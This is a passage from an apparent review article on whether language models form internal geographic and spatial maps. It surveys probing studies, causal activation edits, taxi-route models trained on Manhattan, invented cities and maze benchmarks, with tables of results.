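With a Google model, these scores correlated at 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude for a set of well-known places. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because its name is made up of common words. The researchers supplied only two pairs of places, which give the method little information about the world's layout, so most of the order must already be in the embeddings.

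Feuerstein and colleagues also looked for signs that longitude forms a ring. They used separate reference cities for the stretch from Tokyo east across the Pacific to Manhattan, and the cities in between came out in nearly the right order. If longitude formed a straight line from west to east, Los Angeles would be farther from Tokyo than Manhattan is. The researchers consider the result suggestive and are still testing it.

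### Asking whether each point is land or water

Another way to look for a map is to ask the model about one point at a time. A blogger called henry did this in *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025). Each prompt gave a latitude and longitude and told the model to reply "Land" or "Water". At the usual resolution of two degrees, covering the globe takes 16,200 questions, and the model answers each one without seeing its other answers.

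A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and henry compared the probabilities of the two answers. If a model gave "Land" 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the point counted as 75% land. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, so for their models henry usually asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers. henry then plotted the results as shades of colour to make a map.

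In the Qwen 2.5 series, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the maps improved with model size. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, labelled everything as land. The next, three times larger, placed land mostly in the north-east. The 7-billion-parameter model produced separate blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. The next size up added rough versions of Africa and South America, and still larger models produced maps with sharper edges. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and trained only on text, drew the West better than any model henry had tried until then.

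Factors other than model size also affected the maps. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but its map was much worse than that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One of the mid-sized Qwen maps had a cross running through the points where latitude and longitude were the same number. The Earth has no such feature, so the model must have been responding partly to the digits in the question.

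Several readers objected that the training text is full of coordinates. Wikipedia gives them for many places, and geographical databases list millions more. On this view, the maps show only which coordinates the models have memorized.

In reply, henry conceded that nobody outside the companies can be sure what the training text contains, but thought it unlikely to include the exact question. henry's stronger argument was the shapes the models drew. A model that had memorised a list of places should draw spikes of land around cities, where most of the listed coordinates are. The small models instead drew large, smooth ovals, which henry took as a sign that they had some notion of distance and treated continents as units.

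The smooth shapes are good evidence against a lookup table, but they do not show that the models worked out the continents without coordinates in their training text. Fitting a simple curve to scattered points also produces smooth shapes, and a small model can only fit simple curves. The models may well have remembered coordinates and filled in the gaps between them. That still goes beyond recall, because the answers cover points that no text describes. henry suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1, which drew one of the best maps, partly on artificially generated geographical data.

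The experiment has two other limits. henry deliberately did not score the maps, so the comparison between models rests on how the maps look. The experiment also tests a different skill from the probes, which predict positions from place names. A model could correctly label 48° N, 2° E as land without connecting that point to Paris.

### Size, compression and further training

Godey and colleagues measured the effect of model size more systematically. They fitted probes to many families of open models and found that even tiny models contained some geographical information. Within each family, accuracy generally rose with size. This could have been because larger models give the probe more numbers to work with. To test this, they lengthened the activation lists by repeating them, which adds numbers but no information, and found that the probes did slightly worse.

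Errors fell on every continent, but the gaps between countries grew relative to the average error. Probes for the Pythia models, whose training text is public, tended to be more accurate in countries that the text named more often. A place's population made no difference. This fits the idea that a model learns a region's layout from word statistics in what people write about it.

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, compared 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the 1,000 largest towns in France. They fitted probes on 100 towns and tested them on the other 900. They also asked the models directly for the coordinates. When asked directly, the most accurate model, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, was off by 87 km on average.

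They also tested quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 consistently made the probes less accurate. Models with 70 or 72 billion parameters at 4 bits did no better than models with 7 or 14 billion at 16 bits, and some did worse. Parameter count alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how good a model's internal map is.

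Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, reduced the accuracy of probes on the Llama models but made no significant difference for nearly all the Mistral and Qwen models. Decoupes and Guille suggest that tuning may have removed some geographical information from the Llama models, or only rearranged it so that a linear probe could no longer read it. A non-linear probe could help distinguish these possibilities. The land-or-water maps also varied with further training. A version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for programming drew a much worse map than the general model.

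The wording of the prompt mattered more for Decoupes and Guille than for Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that asking for a place's coordinates made almost no difference. Probes on the French towns did clearly better when the name appeared in a question about the town's location than when it stood alone, possibly because names like "Nice" and "Tours" are also ordinary words. Decoupes and Guille also used the last layer, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark took their main results from a layer 60% of the way through the model.

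Some of the errors in the written answers may have had little to do with the models' internal maps. Certain Mistral and Llama models gave longitudes west of Greenwich without the minus sign, so the westernmost towns of Brittany ended up furthest east. Brest, for example, would be placed near Troyes, in Champagne. A model that makes this mistake has the distance from Greenwich about right but omits which side the town is on.

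### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about where places are, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Accuracy on places held back for testing shows that the probe did not just memorise its examples. It is harder to establish how the information got into the activations and how detailed it is.

One of the readers of jacob_drori's post suspected that much simpler models would give a similar result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places. He fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words appear near each other. They involve no processing of the name beyond averaging the vectors of its words. He also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep places with the same name apart. For the 5,984 test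 places that had an article vector, the results were as follows:

| What the probe used | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

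The article vectors match Pythia on R², so a high R² alone is not evidence of anything beyond word associations. Barenholtz found, for example, that names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to American universities. But the median errors show a difference that R² does not. Llama-2's median error was 758 km, and the article vectors' was more than three times as large, even though using articles settled which place each name meant.

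Much of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz calculated that simply guessing the average position of the places in each country would score 0.96, higher than any of the models. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though this was still higher than the 0.06 for the word vectors.

This probably understates what the model contains. Differences within countries make up about 4% of the worldwide variation in latitude, so predicting them correctly barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear method could use to predict the country, and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Separate signals for each country could not produce that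 result, though signals for smaller regions could.

Barenholtz also withheld whole continents, a harder test than withholding countries. Every probe, including the one on Llama-2, did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This could mean that the model has regional clusters and no overall layout, but it could also be a limitation of linear probes. Karkada and colleagues describe the maps in language models as curved sheets, and a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet will be wrong about a distant part even if the sheet is accurate. Barenholtz also withheld the continents only from the probe, not from the model's training. Chu and colleagues come closer to withholding places from training, though they use smaller regions.

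Barenholtz concludes only that decoding cannot settle whether language models have a model of the world. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, take the maps found in word statistics as evidence that a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation. These results count against the sceptics' assumption that associations and maps are different, since associations between enough places contain a rough map. They also make the map weaker evidence of reasoning.

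A probe also cannot show that the model uses the positions when it answers a question, which was Marcus's objection. The activations might encode the positions without this affecting the output. Testing this requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the answers change, as Chen, Gan and colleagues did in *More than Correlation* (2023).

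## Whether models use the map found inside them

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe placed a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. In an email that Marcus quotes, Ernest Davis proposed a test based on this error, which was to ask the model how far one of these cities is from a city that the probe placed correctly. If the model works out distances from the positions the probe found, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis bet "very long odds" that the answer wouldn't show this error.

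Suppose the probe put Portland, Maine, at 50° W, about 1,600 km east of where it is. A model that relied on this position would overestimate Portland's distance from Toronto, giving about 2,350 km instead of 740 km, and underestimate its distance from Lisbon, giving about 3,400 km instead of 5,000 km. Testing cities on both sides of the ocean helps distinguish this model from one that overestimates distances in general, which would overestimate both.

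If the answers shifted in this way, the most likely explanation would be that the model uses the map. But shared names could produce the same pattern. Many North American towns are named after British ones, and the activations for a name like Durham might mix the two places. The probe would then put the town somewhere between them, in the Atlantic. The model might also confuse the two Durhams when asked for a distance, even if it used no coordinates.

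If a model gave correct distances between cities that the map misplaces, Davis would take that as evidence that the model doesn't use the map. However, the model might have recalled a published distance, so the test needs pairs of cities that nobody has written about together. The error might also come from the probe, which converts the model's own layout into latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe memorises this conversion.

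Linear regression also pulls predictions towards the average of the data. With an R² of 0.91, predicted longitudes are on average about 91% as far from the mean as the true ones. If the mean were near Greenwich, cities at New York's longitude of 74° W would be predicted at about 67° W on average, more than 500 km out to sea. An imperfect probe would therefore put some East Coast cities in the Atlantic even if the model represented them all as being on land.

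### Editing a location inside a model

A causal intervention avoids much of this ambiguity, because the researchers create the error themselves. Barenholtz accepts that such experiments provide evidence that his comparison with word vectors cannot address. To test whether a model uses the position of Tokyo, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Give the model a sentence that mentions Tokyo, and record the activations in one of the middle layers.
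2. Use a probe to read a position from them. It should be near 36° N, 140° E.
3. Change the activations in small steps until the probe's reading moves towards Buenos Aires, at about 35° S, 58° W.
4. Let the remaining layers process the edited activations.
5. Compare the model's output with its normal output, and with its output after random changes of similar size.

Each small step follows the gradient of the probe's error:

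$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t),\, y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations after $t$ steps, $f$ is the probe, $y$ is the target position and $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the target. The derivative gives the change in the activations that reduces this error fastest.

Chen and colleagues made this edit in GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The edit raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. Across many cities, edits towards the true position made the classifier more accurate, edits away from it made it less accurate, and random changes made no difference.

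Chen and colleagues had added the classifier themselves, so they also checked which word the model itself predicted next when a sentence said that a city "is located in the country of". Moving the encoded position closer to the true one raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by almost 50 points, to nearly zero. They think the model was already close to its best, so more precise positions could add little.

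The large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because edits away from the true position could push the activations to values that the later layers never received in training, and that could ruin any answer. The researchers compared their edits with random changes only in the classifier experiment. An edit towards Buenos Aires may also strengthen signals that mark a city as South American, which could raise Argentina's score even if the model doesn't use coordinates.

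Gurnee and Tegmark had already tried simpler interventions on single neurons, the units that each compute part of a layer's output. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they found neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions for space or time. Fixing one time neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. They also set two space neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the places in Wikipedia text where the model's predictions worsened most, but they did not fix a space neuron at a range of values as they had with the time neuron.

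The ten worst cases for one neuron were mainly descriptions of tropical climates. The ten for the other included a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model's loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, which on the usual logarithmic scale means that the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. Because these were the worst cases, they do not show how much the neurons matter overall. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they "conjecture, but do not show" that the model uses its representations of space and time as part of a larger world model.

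### Changing a longitude or a comparison

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 while it answered questions such as "What is the longitude of Korean Empire?" They first found directions in the activations that tracked the model's answers, then shifted the activations for 100 other places along those directions by varying amounts. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated longitude was 0.55, where 1 would mean that a larger shift always gave a higher longitude. For people's birth years, the correlation was 0.84.

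The edits had large side effects. Pushing along the direction for one property also changed answers about others, with an average correlation of 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions encode how large a number is in general, whatever the property. If so, a model that gives a higher longitude after an edit may just be giving a bigger number, without representing the place as farther east on an internal map.

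*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) tested models on comparisons instead of single facts. The yes-or-no questions compared two people or places by a number, such as birth year or latitude, that the model could already state correctly. Interventions on the directions that encode these numbers affected the answers. This is some evidence that models use the encoded values to make comparisons, as a question about Portland and Toronto requires. Models answered about 56% of the latitude questions correctly, compared with about 75% for years of birth and death.

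### Containment and everyday objects

The clearest change to a geographic answer came from an edit that involved no coordinates. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed groups of features (patterns of activation that respond to a particular concept) associated with Texas and activated those associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

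This shows that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The result is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because the edit produced the specific answer they predicted. But the task requires only two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could know both without knowing where Texas is. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

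Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tried to change the spatial relations a model reported between everyday objects. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", found a direction in its activations for each of six relations, and added one of these directions just before the model answered. The model's answer matched the added relation in 74.3% of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% of those for "behind".

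The researchers conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to answer. However, they added the direction at the last token, right before the answer, and counted a success when the expected word appeared. The edit might only have made the word "above" more likely, without changing where the model represents the cup. A better check would be to move the cup in the model's representation and then ask about a third object whose relation to the cup should change.

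### Models trained on cities or routes

Smaller models trained from scratch allow more thorough tests. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained one on calculations involving 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data included a code for each city and the results of seven kinds of calculation, but no coordinates. A map of the world still formed in the model's activations.

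Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the model further on data that included them. After training only on distances, the model could use the new cities in distance questions but not in the other six tasks. Training it on angles instead of distances improved its answers about Atlantis on every task.

Park also fitted a probe to real cities and used it to locate the new ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training included distances as when it did not. A model that had learned about Atlantis from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors.

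This experiment comes closest to Davis's test. It suggests that a model can learn the distances to a city without adding the city to the map that a probe reads. A language model that gives correct distances for a city the probe places in the Atlantic might still be using spatial information stored elsewhere in its activations. Park's model was small and learned only geometry, so this is only a possibility for chatbots.

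A model can also have a good map and still produce bad routes. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines TaxiGPT, a model that Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained on random walks through Manhattan written as compass directions. Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model's map from the routes it produced. The result was tangled, and they concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real streets.

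Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the model, from which they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They edited the taxi's encoded position to put it next to its destination, and checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The model also encoded the direction of the destination. Changing this encoded direction made the taxi head the new way, while removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

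TaxiGPT failed mainly on journeys longer than those it had trained on. It reached 81% of distant destinations, but made an impossible move on 8.5% of the rides. The activations for its 4,516 intersections overlap, and the signal for the current intersection weakens when the model has already made many moves and the destination is still far away. The model can then choose a turn that exists at a different intersection. Strengthening the correct signal made impossible moves much less likely.

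These results weaken any argument that a model must lack a map because it gives bad routes. But TaxiGPT was trained only on routes through one city, so the results do not show that chatbots have a street map.

### Position without heading

TaxiGPT's moves were compass directions, so it never had to track which way the taxi was facing, as ordinary directions require. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three abilities separately: combining relations between objects, tracking a heading through a series of turns, and tracking a position through moves and other operations on coordinates. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were given questions in English, Chinese and Arabic and had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning first.

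Probes could recover position moderately well, with an R² of up to 0.46 on the coordinate task. For heading, R² was about zero in every model and language. The Qwen models' answers fit this pattern:

| Task | Accuracy of the Qwen models | Best R² for the Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 31–50% | 0.37 |
| Heading after a series of turns | 23–28% | About 0 |
| Position after a series of operations | 47–62% | 0.46 |

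Guessing among four compass directions would give 25%. Wrong answers tended to be common directions such as north and east, which suggests that the models relied on word frequency. Llama scored 4% or less on all three tasks, far below guessing, so it may have failed to answer in the required format. Probes recovered relations and positions about as well from Llama as from Qwen.

A model that follows turn-by-turn directions has to update two things:

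$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta_t, \qquad (x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) = (x_t, y_t) + s_t(\cos\theta_{t+1}, \sin\theta_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the heading, measured anticlockwise from east, $\Delta_t$ is the turn (−90° for a right turn), $s_t$ is the distance walked, and $x$ and $y$ are the position coordinates. "Go two blocks east" gives the change in position directly, but "Turn right and go two blocks" gives it only if $\theta$ is known.

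Suppose someone faces north, walks three blocks, turns right, walks two, turns right again and walks one. They end up two blocks east and two north of the start. If they lose track of the first turn, they will think they are one block east and five north, because the mistake rotates every later step. A model that stores position but not heading will make errors on such questions even if its arithmetic is perfect.

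On the coordinate task, An and colleagues also replaced activations in the middle layers with those for a different position. This shifted the answers towards that position, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. When they removed the features most closely tied to space, accuracy fell by 14.5%. They report a 29% reduction on the heading task, but this is hard to interpret because accuracy was already near chance.

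A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the near-chance answers suggest that the models had no usable heading in any form. The finding may not extend to the reasoning models of 2026. A model that writes "now facing east" after each turn can read its heading from its own text instead of keeping it in its activations. An and colleagues suspect that written reasoning helps in this way but did not test this.

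### What the edits have changed so far

Editing the activations of models trained on ordinary text has changed the country GPT-Neo predicts for a city, the longitude Llama 2 states and the state capital Claude 3.5 Haiku names. It has probably changed comparisons of latitude too. No published experiment appears to have changed a place's encoded position in a text-trained model and found matching changes in distances or routes. Only TaxiGPT has clearly been shown to use its map to navigate. All the text-trained models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

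Nobody appears to have run Davis's test either. To avoid the probe's errors, researchers could move Portland's encoded position 1,600 km east and then ask the model how far Portland is from Toronto, Lisbon and a dozen other cities. If the model uses that position, its answers should all fit a single point in the Atlantic. If the edit merely makes the model give larger numbers, the distance it gives to Lisbon will grow when it should shrink.

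## Whether models generalise to places and layouts they have not seen

A model that has only matched patterns should answer well only when a question resembles its training text. If it has learned the layout, it should also be able to route around a closed street, find a shortcut that nobody has described, and infer roughly what lies between places in that text. To test this, researchers need places that are not in the training text. Outsiders don't know what text commercial models were trained on, so researchers usually train smaller models themselves or invent the places.

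### Taxi routes through Manhattan

TaxiGPT comes from the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, each with a compass direction such as N or SW. They generated three sets of routes between pickup and drop-off points from real taxi records. The first set used the shortest routes, the second used the shortest routes after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random routes. They trained a separate model on each set to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far, without giving it a map.

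All three models did well on journeys left out of training. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, meaning they used only real streets and reached the destination. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can pass such tests even if it has learned very little. Their example is a version of Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high. A program that drops each disc into a random column has no information about the board, but its moves are nearly always legal because the columns are rarely full.

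The researchers' own tests compare taxi routes. The first, called compression, uses two routes that reach the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination, so the same continuations are possible after both. The researchers generated continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. They counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%. The second test, called distinction, takes two routes that end at different intersections and checks whether the model accepts different continuations after them.

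The detour test sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving the taxi enough moves to reach its destination. A perfect model would score 1 on the first two tests and 100% on the detour test.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
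| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The two models trained on shortest paths did badly after a few wrong turns, as sceptics would predict, because their efficient training routes rarely included the situations that followed. The model trained on random walks had training data that covered the same streets in far more varied circumstances, and it still reached its destination when the researchers replaced half its turns. It did worse when they chose the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With 75% of turns replaced in this way, 51% of its routes were valid.

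The same difference appeared in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested one model trained on championship games and another trained on artificially generated ones. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal moves, the first model completed 5% of games without an illegal move and the second completed 97%. Marcus allows that an Othello model may be an exception to his claim that language models never form reliable representations, but on this evidence that depends on which games the model was trained on.

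### Turning routes into a map

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. They generated 6,400 routes from each model and processed them one at a time:

1. Start with the real intersections in their true positions and no streets.
2. Follow a route turn by turn. If the map already has a street leaving the intersection in the right direction, take it.
3. If it doesn't, add the real street that leaves in that direction.
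4. If Manhattan has no such street, invent one that leads to a nearby intersection. Choose the intersection from which the rest of the route can continue for longest.
5. Give up on the route if the intersection already has its maximum number of streets, or if the route ends in the wrong place.

This method favours the model, because it adds a false street only when the route cannot continue without one. Even so, the map from the random-walk model, the best of the three, had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The researchers then randomly changed some directions in correct routes, matching the model's error rate. The map from these altered routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random errors do not explain why the model's map was so distorted.

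Some errors may also be more systematic. When TaxiGPT, the random-walk model, confuses intersections in the way Beckmann and colleagues found, the reconstruction has to include a street that does not exist. The test journeys were also longer than the training routes, with a typical destination 32 moves away rather than 9.

Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that had failed the test, the activations after both routes encoded the correct intersection. They then moved the destinations farther away without changing the routes already driven. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still located the taxi correctly in 99.8% of cases. A low score can therefore result from a long and difficult journey ahead, even when the model locates the taxi correctly. Detours had a similar effect. A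 single forced turn did no special harm to the model's record of the taxi's position, but many forced turns left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, which almost never happened in training.

The original scores on the taxi task are a poor guide to the best that such a model can do, because later studies got better results by changing the network and how it was trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a network with more layers and reports substantial gains from the extra depth. It also trained for six passes through the data, because models had generally not finished improving after the single pass in the original study. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several turns ahead instead of one, which improved compression. An additional training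 method then made the models better at handling detours.

The two teams also mean different things by learning a map. Vafa and colleagues require a model to accept every legal route and reject every illegal one, which is also what would matter to a passenger. TaxiGPT fails that standard, however well its activations represent the map. But the sceptics' argument is about what a model can learn from text, and the map inside TaxiGPT is evidence against their position.

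### A city learned from distances and bearings

TaxiGPT learned from routes, but much of what people write about places describes where one thing is in relation to another. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a city's layout from such descriptions alone. They invented a city of 100 by 100 km, with a road every kilometre in both directions and 1,024 named places. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text-only model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but no coordinates.

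After training on 80% of the pairs of places, the model estimated the remaining distances with an average error of 0.11%. When it trained on 40%, the error was 2.63%. A non-linear probe could read each place's coordinates from the activations to within about 1.2 km on average, including places the researchers had left out when fitting the probe. The model had therefore combined separate statements about pairs into a layout of the whole city.

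The experiment's 1,024 places make about 524,000 pairs, so with 80% of the pairs in training, each place would appear with about 800 others. In real text, a small town might appear with only a handful of other places, and few writers give exact distances and bearings. The experiment shows that a model can build a layout from statements about pairs, but it doesn't show how many statements the model needs.

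Xia and colleagues next trained the model on descriptions of the fastest routes between places, with instructions such as going east on one road for 3 km and then north on another. They set aside 200 places for testing. In one version, the training data included routes between these places and the rest of the city, but no routes from one test place to another. The model gave exactly the right route for 83.63% of these unseen journeys.

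In a harder version, the 200 places appeared in no training routes, so the model knew them only from distances and bearings. It got none of the routes exactly right. On average, its routes began about 5 km from the correct starting point and ended about 10 km from the destination, but their overall direction was nearly right. When the researchers skipped the training on distances and bearings, both errors were about 50 km. Learning the layout had therefore helped the model produce routes, even though it had seen no examples of routes involving those places. Park's model did less well. After further training on distances to the invented cities of Atlantis, it could use what it had learned only in distance questions.

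The model performed badly when its route was changed. Xia and colleagues altered one step in each of 10,000 routes that it had got right. When they substituted a different road, the next road the model chose was possible from its new position only 11.85% of the time, and it finished 27 km from the destination on average. When they reversed a direction, such as from east to west, the next road was more often possible, but the model finished 56 km away.

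One possible reason is that the model did not track its position accurately enough. During normal journeys, a probe could read its current location to within about 3 km. That is good for a city 100 km wide, but the roads are only 1 km apart, so the model's estimate could be off by three blocks. Some of the error may come from the probe. The model also recovered better at points where the training routes often turned. Like the fragile taxi models, it was trained only on the best routes. Training on random walks might have made it more robust, but Xia and colleagues did not try this.

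### Withheld blocks of Los Angeles and London

Chu and colleagues ran this kind of test on real cities with larger models. They used a language model to extract phrases such as "Five-minute walk from the beach" from Airbnb listings, in which hosts describe what is near their property. This gave them about 226,000 location-description pairs for Los Angeles and 220,000 for London. They divided each city into a grid and kept all data from a random 20% of the cells out of training. The cells were about 550 by 530 metres in Los Angeles and 1.1 by 1.3 km in London.

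They fine-tuned three open models, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and Gemma 4 with 12 billion, to write a description for a given location. The main comparison was between two ways of giving the location. One was ordinary text, such as "34.062403, -118.372775". The other was a spatial token. For this, an encoder turns the location $x$ into a list of 144 numbers, $u_x$, designed to reflect its position at several scales. A learned matrix $A$ then converts the list to the same length as the model's word embeddings:

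$$Z_x = u_x A$$

The result, $Z_x$, replaces the coordinates in the prompt, so the model receives the location as a single point in a continuous space.

Each model wrote four descriptions per location. Chu and colleagues compared these with the hosts' own descriptions of that location using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning (higher is better). As a baseline, they copied the descriptions of the four nearest training locations. In the table, "seen" locations are those in the training data.

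| Model | Location given as | Los Angeles, seen | Los Angeles, withheld | London, seen | London, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | – | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |
| GPT-OSS | Text | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.552 |
| GPT-OSS | Spatial token | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5 | Text | 0.562 | 0.535 | 0.585 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.5 | Spatial token | 0.554 | 0.543 | 0.577 | 0.561 |
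| Gemma 4 | Text | 0.557 | 0.542 | 0.583 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 | Spatial token | 0.552 | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.562 |

Text coordinates did better than the spatial token in five of the six comparisons on seen locations. An exact coordinate works like a name for one spot, so it is easy to attach a description to it. In the withheld cells, the spatial token did better in all six comparisons, by small margins of 0.002 to 0.020. On a second measure, which compares wording, text was slightly ahead for Qwen3.5 in Los Angeles.

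Both formats scored higher than copying from the neighbours, usually by more than the difference between the two formats. The score for copying dropped sharply beyond about 200 metres from the nearest training location, while the models' scores fell more slowly. Chu and colleagues also tested models given an arbitrary identifier for each cell. These did worse than copying in both cities, as expected if a model needs to know where a new cell is relative to familiar ones.

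This is evidence that the models learned something about how descriptions vary across a city, but weaker evidence that they learned a street-level layout. A host's description often remains true a few hundred metres away, and a model could beat the neighbours partly by writing more typical phrases than any four individual hosts. The cells were also missing only from the fine-tuning data, and all three models had presumably been trained on text about Santa Monica and Camden before. Chu and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 scored below randomly picked descriptions before fine-tuning, but that may be because the models had not yet learned to write like Airbnb hosts.

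Chu and colleagues also tested whether the generated descriptions were useful for training, instead of judging them by their resemblance to the hosts' own. They trained a separate model to find the location a description refers to, then added generated descriptions of sparsely covered areas to its training data. In London, adding Gemma 4's spatial-token descriptions raised the share of test descriptions whose true location fell in the model's top 1% of the map from 55.07% to 55.96%. Copied neighbours' descriptions raised it to 55.52%. The improvement is small, but the generated descriptions added something useful that copying did not.

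### Shortcuts and mazes

None of these experiments tested the large commercial models. A classic psychological test of survey knowledge is whether an animal or person can take a shortcut after following a roundabout route. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, included it in SPACE, a set of tests based on research into human and animal cognition. They showed each model a walk through one of ten environments that reached a goal by detours, then asked it to find a shorter route there. Models earn points for reaching the goal, but fewer if they take a longer route.

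GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 6.4% on shortcuts when it saw the walk from eye level and 26.6% when it received a series of small maps made of text characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% and 20%. The researchers did not report human scores for shortcuts, but they did for a task that involved picking the correct sketch map out of four. After the eye-level walk, people were right 96.6% of the time and the best model 33.3%. With text maps the gap was much narrower, at 66.7% for people and 51.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

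A maze is easier in one respect, because the prompt can include the whole layout. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same mazes in two text formats. One was a list of connections between cells, such as (0,0) to (0,1). The other was a grid of characters, with "#" for a wall and "." for an open path. The scores below are for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with 50 mazes of each size.

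| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 7×7, list | 7×7, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

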